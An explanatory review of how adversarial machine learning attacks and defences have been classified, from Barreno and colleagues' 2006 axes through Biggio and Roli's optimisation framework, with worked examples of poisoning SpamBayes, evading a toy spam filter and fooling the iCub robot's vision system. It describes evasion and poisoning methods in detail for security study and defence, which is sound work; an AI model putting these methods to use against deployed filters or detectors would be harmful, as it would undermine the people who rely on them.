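# Taxonomies of adversarial machine learning attacks and defences, from Biggio and Roli's review to its successors

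## What is being classified, and the first taxonomy of 2006

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack systems that learn from data, and how to build such systems to withstand attack. The field grew out of spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces its first work to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a junk email past a filter while keeping it readable. Around 2014, researchers found that image-recognition networks make similar mistakes on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, and the number of papers rose sharply. By then, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) had already sorted the attacks into classes, and much of its vocabulary is still in use.

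In this field, a taxonomy sorts attacks or defences into classes by stated properties. Those properties are hard to understand without knowing what is being attacked, so it is easiest to start by describing the parts of one ordinary system.

### A filter that learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a few labels, here spam or ham (legitimate mail). The designer collects training data, which are emails that already have the right label, and a learning algorithm uses them to work out how to label new ones, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The algorithm uses features, which are measurable properties of an email, such as whether it contains the word "meeting". It produces parameters, which are numbers that set how much each feature counts.

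SpamBayes, an open-source filter, is a convenient specimen because Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, took it apart in print and then attacked it. Its parameters are scores, one for each word. If a word occurs in a fraction *s* of the spam and a fraction *h* of the ham, its raw score is

score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Suppose the training data hold 100 spams and 100 hams, and "meeting" occurs in 2 of the spams and 40 of the hams. The word's score is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.05, which makes it a strong sign of ham. SpamBayes then smooths the scores so that a word it has seen only once or twice does not count too much. It combines the scores of the most telling words, up to 150 of them, into a single score for the message. The filter labels the message ham if this score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it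 is in between.

Many other learners search for their parameters. They need a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the predictions are, and they look for the classifier *f* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

sum of loss(*y*, *f*(*x*)) over all training examples + λ · ρ(*f*)

Here *x* is an email, *y* its true label, ρ(*f*) a penalty on complicated classifiers, and λ the weight of that penalty. A common way to search is to compute the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and step against it to lower the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Security Matters* that an attacker who knows the model can instead take the gradient with respect to the input, and find which small changes to the input would push the classifier towards a mistake.

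Training time is when the algorithm fits the parameters. Test time is when the trained classifier labels new inputs, which, despite the name, includes all everyday use. A filter that retrains every week alternates between the two. Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Spammers break this assumption by deliberately changing their messages to fool the filter.

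Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". Poisoning means tampering with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the resulting model misbehaves. A spammer might send harmless-looking messages built from the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter treats those words as signs of legitimate email after its next retraining. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data, the model or its users. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an outsider who learns how a filter handles certain keywords and infers from this who normally writes to the filter's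 owners or what they write about.

Whether an attack works depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A threat model states all three explicitly, and a claim that a filter is secure is incomplete without one. In the poisoning example, the goal might be to get one advertisement into many inboxes. The attacker might know that the filter scores words and retrains weekly, and be able to send mail but not choose how the victim labels it. Changing one of these assumptions can change whether the attack works. For instance, if the victim labels the training mail by hand, the harmless-looking messages may never enter the training set as ham.

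The later taxonomies also cover language models, which need a few more terms. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. The text a user gives it is the prompt. A company that builds a product on the model usually places its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's text. An agent is a language model connected to tools with which it can act, such as a browser or a terminal. An email that fools an agent may therefore lead it to send money, whereas a fooled spam filter only puts the email in the wrong folder.

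### Four ways for a taxonomy to fail

A taxonomy of attacks lacks *exclusivity* if an attack can fit two classes at once, so that a count of attacks by class counts it twice. It lacks *coverage* if an attack fits no class. It lacks *agreement* if two competent people can read the same definitions and put the same attack in different classes. It lacks *usefulness* if a class is clear but doesn't help a defender decide what to do next.

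These requirements conflict with one another. A class named "other" guarantees coverage but makes the taxonomy less useful, and very fine classes tend to be useful to specialists but hard for anyone else to apply consistently. No taxonomy should be expected to pass all four tests outright, so it is more informative to see which tests it fails, and on which attacks.

### Three axes and eight cells

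In 2006, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. They extended the work in 2010 and added spam examples, which are easier to follow.

The *influence* axis describes what the attacker can do. In a causative attack, the attacker alters the classifier by changing its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker sends inputs to the trained classifier, and may observe its responses, without affecting training.

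*Security violation* describes the harm. In an integrity attack, harmful inputs get through as false negatives. An availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually because the classifier blocks harmless inputs (false positives). Both terms have since taken on wider meanings, because many classifiers don't sort inputs into harmful and harmless. In the wider sense, an integrity violation means the system gives the result the attacker wants while otherwise working normally, and an availability violation means it becomes unusable, or much less useful, for legitimate users.

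*Specificity* is how narrow the attacker's target is. A targeted attack aims at a specific input or a small set of inputs, while an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class, such as any spam message.

Two options on each of three axes make eight cells, and the 2010 version has a spam example for each.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Mis-train the filter so that it passes one particular spam | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks one particular legitimate message |
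| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Mis-train the filter so that it passes any one of many variants of a spam | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks normal mail in general |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam until it passes | Flood one person's inbox with replies to spam that person never sent |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Try many spams and use whichever passes | Flood any of several inboxes, for instance within one organisation |

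The causative integrity example works because a simple filter ignores word order. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" has the same words as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so a filter that learns to accept the second will accept the first. The attacker has to get the decoy into the training data before the campaign starts, and the attack is harder with words already strongly associated with spam. In the causative availability cells, the spammer fills spam with ordinary words until the filter treats those words as signs of spam. Spammers routinely carry out exploratory integrity attacks by using synonyms, odd spellings and doctored headers.

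The example of an exploratory availability attack is odd because it works just as well on someone who has no spam filter. A spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge mailing, and the victim is flooded with bounce messages, holiday notices and angry replies. Barreno and colleagues concede that almost any denial-of-service attack falls here and that attacks of this kind on the learning component are uncommon. They guess that someone who wants to deny service and cannot touch the training data has easier ways to do it. They sketch two attacks that would involve the learner. An attacker could send intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so that an automatic defence blocks that machine, or could send a mass of image attachments to a filter that analyses images slowly. In the 2006 version, the table of attacks has no entry for the indiscriminate half of this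 cell, and as late as 2014 Biggio and colleagues wrote that such attacks were "not currently considered to be of interest". An empty cell can point to attacks that nobody has tried yet, but filling one with attacks on something other than the classifier is a worse sign, because the scheme is meant to sort attacks on learning.

"Availability" is the term with the least settled meaning. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. The 2010 definition is denial of service, usually through false positives. An attack that makes a filter let in nearly all spam is an availability attack under the 2006 definition, since the filter has become worthless, but it looks like an integrity attack under the 2010 one, since every error is a false negative.

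The categories overlap most on the specificity axis, which separates targeted from indiscriminate attacks. When Barreno and colleagues placed ten published works in the taxonomy's cells, seven landed in more than one, and all seven appeared under both targeted and indiscriminate. Two also appeared under both integrity and availability, but none under both causative and exploratory. Some of these works contain several attacks, so the count overstates the problem, but the pattern is still clear. Barreno and colleagues describe each axis as a spectrum, especially this one. The targeted cells also differ in what counts as the target, which is a particular message in three of them and a particular person in the fourth.

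They make a substantive argument that the taxonomy is useful. They describe an attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then chooses a procedure for producing test inputs. The algorithm produces a classifier from training data that neither side chose. The attacker's procedure produces inputs, using as much knowledge of the data and the classifier as the setting allows, and each side is scored on the classifier's errors. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes the training data, so the influence axis determines which moves each side makes and when. The other two axes determine the scoring. False negatives carry a high penalty for the defender in an integrity attack, as false positives do in an availability attack, and a targeted attack concentrates the penalty on a few inputs. A defender who can place an attack on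 all three axes therefore knows which moves the attacker can make and which errors to count.

The taxonomy has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. Barreno and colleagues assumed, as is standard in computer security, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and in 2010 they added that the attacker often knows something about the training data too. When they discuss knowledge, they treat it as part of the attacker's capability. Assuming a knowledgeable attacker is a sensible default for a cautious defender, but it puts an attacker who has all the model's parameters in the same cell as one who is guessing from outside.

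### How much training data does a poisoner need?

Causative attacks interested the Berkeley group most, because only learning systems are vulnerable to them. The seriousness of the threat depends on how much of the training data an attacker must control, and few people would need to worry if it were half.

In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that an attacker who controls a fraction ε / (1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate below ε. To prevent an error rate below 5%, the attacker needs to control a little under 4.8% of the data.

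Barreno and colleagues worked out a more concrete case, which belongs in the causative, targeted, integrity cell. Their detector is deliberately naive. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, treats everything inside as normal and everything outside as an anomaly, and retrains on whatever it has judged normal. The attacker wants one particular point outside the sphere to end up inside, and so keeps supplying points at the edge of the sphere on the side facing the goal. Each one is only just normal, and each drags the average a little further. The drag weakens as points pile up, because one new point among *n* shifts the average by only one *n*-th of the radius. Adding up these shrinking steps gives the price of moving the sphere by *D* radii when it starts with *N* honest points:

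attack points needed ≥ *N* · (e^*D* − 1)

With 1,000 honest points, moving the sphere by one radius takes about 1,700 attack points, by two radii about 6,400 and by three about 19,000. The number of attack points needed rises exponentially with distance, which favours the defender. The model assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data, and fresh honest data would presumably push the number higher.

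The results against a real filter, SpamBayes, were far less reassuring. Nelson and colleagues built inboxes from a public research collection of 92,189 emails and modelled an attacker who wants the filter to discard legitimate mail. The attacker can write the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and the victim always trains on the attack messages correctly labelled as spam.

The attack works by changing word scores. If an attacker adds 20 spams that all contain "meeting" to the earlier inbox of 100 spams and 100 hams, the word occurs in 22 of 120 spams and its raw score rises from 0.05 to 0.31. A rare word's score rises much more. If the same 20 messages also contain a client's surname that had occurred in one ham and no spam, its score rises from 0 to 0.94.

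In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows only what language the victim writes in and sends messages containing an enormous word list. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings found in real emails. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on messages held back from training. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues caution that, although the attack messages are few, they are very large. When they made up 2% of all messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

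The focused attack targets one email that the attacker expects the victim to receive, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam containing them. The experiment used inboxes of 5,000 messages, 20 randomly chosen target emails and 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's label changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, SpamBayes still misclassified the target 32% of the time.

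Both attacks are causative availability attacks. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted, so they fill the two causative cells in the right-hand column of the table. Nelson and colleagues also show that both are versions of one attack, in which the attacker picks the message that most raises the expected spam score of the next legitimate email, given what the attacker believes about that email. An attacker with no particular beliefs about the email should include every possible word, while one who knows it exactly needs to include only the words it contains. The two cells therefore differ here largely in how much the attacker knows, so the specificity axis reflects attacker knowledge, which has no axis of its own in the taxonomy.

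The separation still matters a good deal to a defender, as the group's own countermeasure, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), shows. Before accepting a new message for training, the defender trains small filters with and without it and compares their accuracy on a quiz set of emails whose labels are known. If the message clearly lowers accuracy, the defender rejects it. Barreno and colleagues tested this in 2010 on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, 1% of them attack messages. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes still labelled as ham or, for the focused attack, the share of target emails.

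| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused attack, half the target's words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused attack, all the target's words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI caught every dictionary message but mostly failed against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. This is probably because a dictionary message damages the classification of all sorts of mail, including the mail in the quiz set, while a focused message damages only one future email, which probably resembles nothing in the quiz set. The defence also made training take about a hundred times as long in the group's unoptimised version. The specificity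 axis did worst on the exclusivity test, but it does rather well on the usefulness test because it predicts whether this defence will work.

The same experiment includes an attack that is hard to classify. The spammer makes the filter block legitimate mail because, as the Berkeley group explains, an exasperated user will switch the filter off, and then the spam arrives. This is an availability attack if judged by the filter's errors, but it looks like an indirect integrity attack if judged by the spammer's goal. Nelson and colleagues go by the errors, which is the more workable rule because errors can be counted, unlike most motives. But the axis is supposed to describe the attacker's goal, and someone who starts from the goal will classify the attack differently.

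### Privacy, and the taxonomies that followed

The 2006 scheme also had no cell for an attacker who wants to learn confidential facts about the training set and has no interest in causing errors. Barreno and colleagues had remarked that a classifier's decision boundary, the border between what it accepts and what it rejects, might reveal such facts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares three authors with the 2006 paper, acknowledged the omission and added privacy as a third kind of security violation, increasing the number of cells from eight to twelve.

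Privacy attacks can be exploratory or causative. In an exploratory attack, the attacker probes a trained model to learn about its training data. Biggio and colleagues illustrate the causative kind with a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker plants malicious PDFs that carry marks of a particular author in the training data, then checks whether other files with those marks now set off the detector. From the pattern of alarms, the attacker may learn something about who wrote the other files in the training set.

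Huang and colleagues paired the new class with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork had introduced some years before. Take two databases that differ in a single person's row, and a procedure *M* that publishes something computed from a database with some random noise mixed in. The procedure has ε-differential privacy if, for every possible output *t* and every such pair of databases,

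log( Pr[*M*(first database) = *t*] / Pr[*M*(second database) = *t*] ) ≤ ε

With ε at 0.1, no output can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one database than under the other, so an observer learns very little about that person's row from the output. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other row, or wrote those rows, and has unlimited computing power, provided that the number of queries stays small compared with the size of the database. The same defence therefore covers both exploratory and causative privacy attacks, so the influence axis matters less to the defender here than it does for spam.

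The 2011 paper has a second poisoning study, this time in an integrity cell. The target is a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like so that it can spot denial-of-service attacks. The attacker adds junk traffic along one route during training, so the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal and later misses the real attack. The researchers tried increasing the junk by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Faster increases made the detector miss attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. The researchers called this gradual poisoning the boiling frog. None of the taxonomy's three axes records how quickly the attacker increases the junk traffic, though this would be useful to a defender deciding how often to retrain.

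Huang and colleagues did not resolve the existing ambiguity in the definition of availability. Their list of definitions returns to errors of both kinds, but their explanation a few lines later mentions only false positives.

Most researchers now call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion". Exploratory attacks also include probing a model for private information, which isn't evasion, though Biggio and Roli treat the two terms as equivalent. Their review, published in a journal in 2018, gave the attacker's knowledge its own heading and treated an attack as an optimisation problem. Two years earlier, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had classified attackers of deep neural networks by goal and capability, and in 2022 Antonio Cinà and colleagues surveyed poisoning alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a taxonomy in January 2024 and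 revised it in March 2025. Taxonomies for agents followed in 2026.

| Date | Taxonomy | What it sorts, and by what |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, extended 2010 | Barreno and colleagues | Attacks on classifiers, by influence, security violation and specificity |
| 2011 | Huang and colleagues | The same, with privacy as a third security violation |
| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues | Attacks on learned models, deep networks included, by the attacker's goals and capabilities |
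| 2018 | Biggio and Roli | Attacks on supervised learning, by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability |
| 2022 | Cinà and colleagues | Poisoning attacks, backdoors included, and the defences against them |
| January 2024 | NIST, first edition | Attacks and mitigations, with predictive and generative models treated separately |
| March 2025 | NIST, revised edition | The same field, with misuse among the attacker's goals against generative models |
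| 2026 | Agent taxonomies | Attacks on systems in which a language model acts through tools |

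## Biggio and Roli's scheme, in which an attack is an optimisation problem

The 2006 axes describe the kinds of attack a defender should expect, but not in enough detail to carry one out as a test. Biggio and Roli wanted a description of the attacker from which a designer could compute the attack. They complain that security work tends to be reactive. An attacker finds a way in, the designer studies the attack and patches the system, and the patch does nothing against attacks nobody has seen yet. They recommend going through this cycle before release, with the designer modelling an attacker, simulating the attack, measuring the damage and adding a countermeasure if the damage is serious.

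The model of the attacker has three parts: goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio, Roli and Giorgio Fumera published a version of it in 2014, and the 2018 review adds their group's later work on deep networks and on classifiers with many classes. Once a designer has specified the three parts, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem, a search for the option that makes some quantity as large as possible.

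### Describing the attacker

The attacker's *goal* has three settings. The security violation (integrity, availability or privacy) and the attack specificity (from targeted to indiscriminate) come from the older taxonomies. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) added the third, *error specificity*, in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, because "misclassified" becomes ambiguous when there are more than two classes. A spam filter can misclassify spam only as ham, but a system that recognises 28 objects can misclassify a cup in 27 ways. An error-generic attacker accepts any wrong answer, while an error-specific attacker wants a particular one. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) illustrate the first with a known terrorist who only needs a surveillance system not to recognise him, and the second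 with an impostor who has to pass for one specific user.

The review uses "targeted" and "indiscriminate" differently from a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues, which called attacks targeted if they were meant to produce a specific wrong answer and indiscriminate if any wrong answer would do. An attack meant to make a camera mistake one employee for anyone else is targeted and error-generic in the review, but indiscriminate in the 2016 paper. An attack meant to make the camera identify every visitor as the director is indiscriminate and error-specific in the review, but targeted in the 2016 paper. Anyone who reads "targeted attack" in a paper on deep networks therefore has to check which convention it follows.

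*Knowledge* is a list of four things an attacker might know:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

*D* is the training data, *X* the set of features, *f* the learning algorithm and the quantity it minimises during training, and *w* the parameters learned in training. A hat over a symbol, as in D̂, means that the attacker has only a substitute or an estimate. The review defines four levels of attacker knowledge.

| Level | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
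|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (PK), white-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (LK-SD), grey-box | Substitute | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (LK-SL), grey-box | Substitute | Known | Substitute | Estimated |
| Zero knowledge (ZK), black-box | Substitute | Guessed | Substitute | Estimated |

An attacker who cannot see inside the target collects substitute data from a similar source, and may send some of it to the target to find out which labels it gives. The attacker then trains a *surrogate model* on these data, prepares the attack against it with full knowledge of its parameters, and tries the result on the real target. Attacks that still work there are said to *transfer*. A surrogate also helps an attacker who knows the target fully but cannot optimise against it. A decision tree, for instance, is a chain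 of yes-or-no questions and has no gradient to follow, so the attacker can train a smoother model to imitate it. Biggio and Roli also class this case as LK-SL.

A year before the review, Muñoz-González and colleagues used LK-SL for an attacker who has the real training data, perhaps because the data are public, and lacks only the algorithm. In the review, the label covers an attacker who has neither. Two papers with some of the same authors can therefore report "LK-SL" results for attackers of unequal strength.

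Biggio and Roli argue that "zero knowledge" is also something of a misnomer. Attackers who use only a system's answers to queries still know something about it, although papers had presented such attacks as requiring no real knowledge of the target. Everybody knows what a malware detector is for, and an attacker also has to know roughly what it examines. If it monitors programs while they run, inserting code that never runs will change nothing. Likewise, anyone attacking a network that tells animals apart knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. The bottom row of the table is better read as describing an attacker who guesses about everything than one who knows nothing.

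*Capability* consists of the attack's influence (exploratory or causative, as in the 2006 scheme) and a set of permitted changes, written Φ. If the attacker starts from some samples *D_c*, then Φ(*D_c*) contains every altered version that still serves the attacker's purpose. For example, malware must still do its damage, so its author can add instructions that never run but cannot freely delete the ones that matter. As a result, the instruction counts that a detector uses as features can often rise but not fall. In poisoning attacks, someone other than the attacker often assigns the labels, and Φ has to reflect that.

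The settings with fixed options allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible attackers, not counting the choice of Φ. Many of these combinations are meaningless. For example, both kinds of specificity describe which inputs the system should get wrong and how, but an attacker seeking private information may not want it to get anything wrong.

### From a description to an attack

A designer who has written down θ and Φ still needs one thing, a number *A* that measures how well an attack achieves the attacker's goal. The best attack is then

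D_c⋆ ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)  (1)

Here "arg max" means the option that gives the largest value. Of all the sets of altered samples that the attacker could produce, the formula selects the one that scores highest, given what the attacker knows. The formula is very general, and the main task is choosing *A* and Φ for a particular kind of attack.

For evasion, the attacker can treat each input separately. Suppose the classifier gives the input *x* a score *f_i*(*x*) for every class *i* and answers with the highest-scoring class. If the true class is *k*, an error-generic attacker wants some other class to overtake it by as much as possible, and so solves

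maximise Ω(x′) = (largest f_l(x′) among classes l ≠ k) − f_k(x′)  (2)

subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub  (3)

If a picture of a cup scores 5 for cup, 3 for detergent and 1 for plate, Ω is 3 − 5 = −2, and the classifier is right. If a change to the picture brings the scores to 3.5, 4 and 1, Ω is 0.5 and the classifier labels it "detergent". An error-specific attacker uses the same expression with its sign reversed, and *k* now stands for the class the attacker wants. To have the original cup classified as a plate, the attacker has to raise 1 − 5 = −4 above zero, a larger gap than the −2 for detergent. In general, the error-generic attacker aims for the nearest rival class, while the error-specific attacker may have to change the input more to reach the chosen one.

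The constraints in (3) define Φ. The first limits the distance *d* between the original and the altered input, and the choice of distance affects how the change looks. If *d* is the straight-line distance (ℓ2) or the largest change to any one value (ℓ∞), the attack spreads small changes over the whole image, like a slight blur. If *d* is the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), the attack alters a few pixels a lot, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise. The second constraint sets a lower and an upper bound on each value. For pixels these are usually 0 and 255, but an attacker can also freeze a pixel by setting both bounds to its current value, and freezing every pixel outside one patch produces an attack that someone could print on a sticker.

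To solve the problem, Melis and colleagues compute the gradient of Ω with respect to the input and move the input a small step in the direction that improves Ω. If the step leaves the permitted region, they move the input back to the nearest permitted point. They repeat this until Ω almost stops improving. The method is fast, but it can stop at a local optimum and miss the best attack, so a classifier that withstands it may still be vulnerable to attacks that a better search would find.

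### One message and three words

A toy spam filter makes the procedure concrete and also shows why Biggio and Roli disagree with much of the deep-learning literature about how far an attacker should go. The filter looks for three words. Let *x*1 be 1 if the message contains "winner" and 0 if not, and let *x*2 and *x*3 do the same for "offer" and "meeting". The filter computes

score = 2·x1 + x2 − x3 − 0.5

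and labels the message spam if the score is positive. The spammer's message contains "winner" and "offer" but not "meeting", so it is (1, 1, 0) and scores 2.5.

No single change is enough. Dropping "winner" leaves a score of 0.5, and dropping "offer" or adding "meeting" leaves 1.5. Dropping "winner" and adding "meeting" lowers the score to −0.5, so a spammer who wants the smallest successful change can stop there. Dropping "offer" as well lowers the score to −1.5, which seems unnecessary because the message was already getting through.

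Now suppose the spammer tested these messages on a surrogate, and the real filter adds 0.5 where the surrogate subtracts 0.5. Every score is then 1 higher on the real filter. The two-change message scores 0.5, and the filter catches it. The three-change message scores −0.5 and passes. The third change was unnecessary against the surrogate, but it lowered the score enough to make up for the difference between the two filters.

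This is the difference between a minimum-distance attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a maximum-confidence attack, which sets a limit on the changes and pushes the input as far into the wrong class as that limit allows. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples ought to be minimally changed. A real attacker seldom has reason to stop at the decision boundary. A spammer's message must still sell something, and that constraint belongs in Φ. If the advertisement is worthless without the word "offer", Φ excludes the third change.

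The designer can also vary the attacker's budget and plot the model's performance against it, which gives a *security evaluation curve*. The budget might be the number of changed words, the distance *d_max* or the number of poisoned training points. The toy case has eight possible messages, and the surrogate labels five of them spam. The table shows how many of these five each filter still catches when the spammer knows the filter exactly and makes the best use of the changes allowed.

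| Changes allowed | Caught by the filter with −0.5 | Caught by the filter with +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The filter with +0.5 resists attack longer, but it labels a message spam even if it contains none of the three words, as most ordinary mail would. A designer who tested both filters on ordinary mail would choose the other one, and would not find out that changing a single word defeats that filter four times out of five. The review makes the same point with two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross.

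Biggio and Roli also argue for maximum-confidence attacks on the grounds that a curve supports a statement of the form "if the change is no larger than ε, performance drops by no more than δ", while minimal changes only show the average change needed. This argument is weaker, because if the attacker knows the filter exactly, the whole curve can be drawn from the smallest successful change for each message, by counting the messages whose smallest change fits the budget. The table above can be worked out that way. A gradient search can also miss the best attack, so a curve drawn with one shows what that attack achieved but doesn't guarantee that performance can't drop further.

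Attacks on defended or poorly known systems give their position better support. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used high-confidence inputs to break several defences built against minimally changed ones. Inputs well inside the wrong class also transfer better from surrogates, as the three-change message did.

### The robot that took detergent for a cup

The review's example of an evasion curve comes from Melis and colleagues, who attacked the vision system of iCub, a humanoid research robot. Retraining a deep network for every new object would be impractical, so the robot runs each picture through an already trained network and takes the 4,096 outputs of the second-to-last layer. It passes these "deep features" to a much smaller classifier, which it can update whenever a human teacher corrects it.

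The task was to recognise 28 objects, four each of seven kinds, such as cups and detergents. The security test used 100 pictures per object. It compared three versions of the small classifier, all support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes by as wide a margin as they can. The first drew straight boundaries in the space of deep features, and the second drew curved ones. The third added a defence to the curved version. If no class had a positive score for a picture, the robot rejected the picture as suspicious and could ask its teacher for the label.

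Under attack, the two undefended classifiers lost accuracy at about the same rate as the permitted distance grew. The classifier with rejection lost accuracy more slowly, and at the smallest distances it did a little better than with no attack. The researchers suggest that a slightly altered picture first lands in a "blind spot", a region of feature space far from all the training pictures, where the rejection rule catches it. As the distance grows, the picture moves among genuine examples of the wrong object, where no rule based on distance from the training data can catch it. Making the rule stricter improved security but caused more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

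In one example, the system still labelled a picture of a detergent bottle correctly when an attack had altered it by an ℓ2 distance of 100, but labelled it a cup at 250. A distance of 250 spread evenly over the picture would change each colour value by about one step on a scale of 256. According to Biggio and Roli, the changes start to become visible at distances of 150 to 200.

Melis and colleagues also measured how far small changes to a picture shift the network's deep features. They moved pictures by an ℓ2 distance of 10, once in random directions and once in the direction the attack would choose. The random changes shifted the features by 0.022 on average and the adversarial ones by 2.386, over a hundred times as much. The vulnerability therefore lies partly in the network that produces the features, and retraining the small classifier on top cannot remove it. An attack that stopped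 at the first wrong label would probably have missed this, because it would have produced mostly blind-spot examples and made the rejection rule look better than it was.

In the 2017 experiment, the researchers altered image files and didn't make a physical object. To simulate a sticker, they confined one attack to the pixels of the detergent's label. That attack worked, but it was easier for a person to notice.

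### Did the field begin in 2014?

A curve drawn with a weak attack makes the system look more secure than it is, as a 2013 study illustrates. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to evade it. Against the version with a nonlinear SVM, which draws curved boundaries, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation but guessed that the nonlinear transformation hid the features that mattered and that an attacker could not easily invert it.

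Biggio and Roli reply that the attack could fool linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the toy spam filter does, but was too simple to fool any others. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient already shows which features to change and in which direction. Later in 2013, Biggio and Roli and six co-authors, including Šrndić and Laskov, published a gradient attack on nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. The original result correctly measured the effect of one attack, but its authors had mistaken it for a property of the classifier.

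The episode is part of the review's longer argument about the age of the field. Many papers on deep networks date the discovery of adversarial examples to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published theirs. Biggio and Roli start from the spam filters of 2004 and mention still earlier work by Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues, who had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material. By 2010 it was common knowledge in the field that a spammer could beat a linear filter by changing the words with the largest weights first ("winner", in the toy example). Researchers had also proposed evening out the weights so that the spammer would have to change more words. NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and the annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

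The 2013 and 2014 discoveries used similar mathematics for different purposes. The first group wanted to know how an attacker would get past a detector. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x) ≠ f(x′)

They expected to see changes to the background or to the structure of the object, but found changes that people could hardly see. The habit of looking for minimum-distance attacks comes from this work. It suits a study of how sensitive a network is, but researchers adopted it for security evaluation without much thought about whether real attackers try to keep their changes small.

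Biggio and Roli count several later results as rediscoveries. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation, a training method that hides the gradients an attacker would follow. Researchers broke it the next year by attacking a smoother surrogate model, which is essentially the limited-knowledge attack of 2013. Researchers working on deep networks also rediscovered attacks that repeatedly step along the gradient and return to the permitted region. Earlier papers had used these attacks on other classifiers.

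Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history because their own 2013 paper is central to it. They are plainly right about the dates, and the distillation case suggests that ignorance of the older work did harm. It is harder to argue that earlier researchers foresaw the 2014 finding that an accurate image classifier could fail on a picture that looks unchanged. Spammers visibly mangle their messages, and nothing in the spam literature suggested such a failure. Biggio and Roli themselves call the finding surprising.

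### Poisoning, a problem inside a problem

Equation (1) covers poisoning as well, but the computation is much harder. An evader faces a model that stays put. A poisoner changes the training data, the training data change the model, and only then does it become clear how much damage the poison has done. The review writes this as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

choose D_c′ in Φ(D_c) to maximise loss(D_val, w⋆)  (4)

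where w⋆ is the w that minimises objective(D_tr ∪ D_c′, w)  (5)

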